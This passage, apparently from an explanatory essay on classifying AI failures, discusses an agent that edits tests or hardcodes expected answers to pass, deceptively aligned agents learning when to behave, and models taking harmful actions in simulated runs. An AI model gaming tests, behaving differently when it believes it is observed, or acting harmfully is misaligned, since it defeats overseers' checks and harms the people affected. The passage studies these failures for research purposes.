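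Whether a repair has worked depends mainly on the cause. If the grader gave credit for edited tests, developers should correct the grader and retrain. If the test files were locked during training, they should add tasks where the agent can edit tests but gains nothing by it. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralization in a simple video game. For a deceptively aligned agent, the same extra tasks might only teach it when to behave. The number of edited tests could fall to zero in all three cases.

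Locking the test files again would also bring the number to zero, whatever the cause, but it wouldn't change the agent. The agent might then write the expected answers into the program.

Anthropic's newer models took the harmful action in about 30 percent of the recreated runs, down from 80. The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though it has some evidence that additional alignment training reduced it. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would do so on real systems.

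### Using rough categories in research

The categories can still help people looking for solutions. Shah advises against sorting arbitrary failures into outer and inner, but regards some cases as clear. Specification gaming occurs when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus points because its designers rewarded the points. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the end runs to the end even when the coin is elsewhere. Shah would keep the underlying ideas as parts of a plan to decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the model still acts badly.

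Amodei and colleagues used their categories in much the same way. They sorted problems by where in the design process things go wrong, and proposed different experiments for each category. Overlap between categories is acceptable in a research program, as it is in a planning list of agent failures.

The team behind the test-editing agent could likewise start investigating before agreeing on a label. It could check the training records for rewarded edits, run the agent on tasks with editable tests, and change the agent's beliefs about the grader to see whether the edits stop. It would need to settle on a category before reporting that specification gaming had fallen by half.
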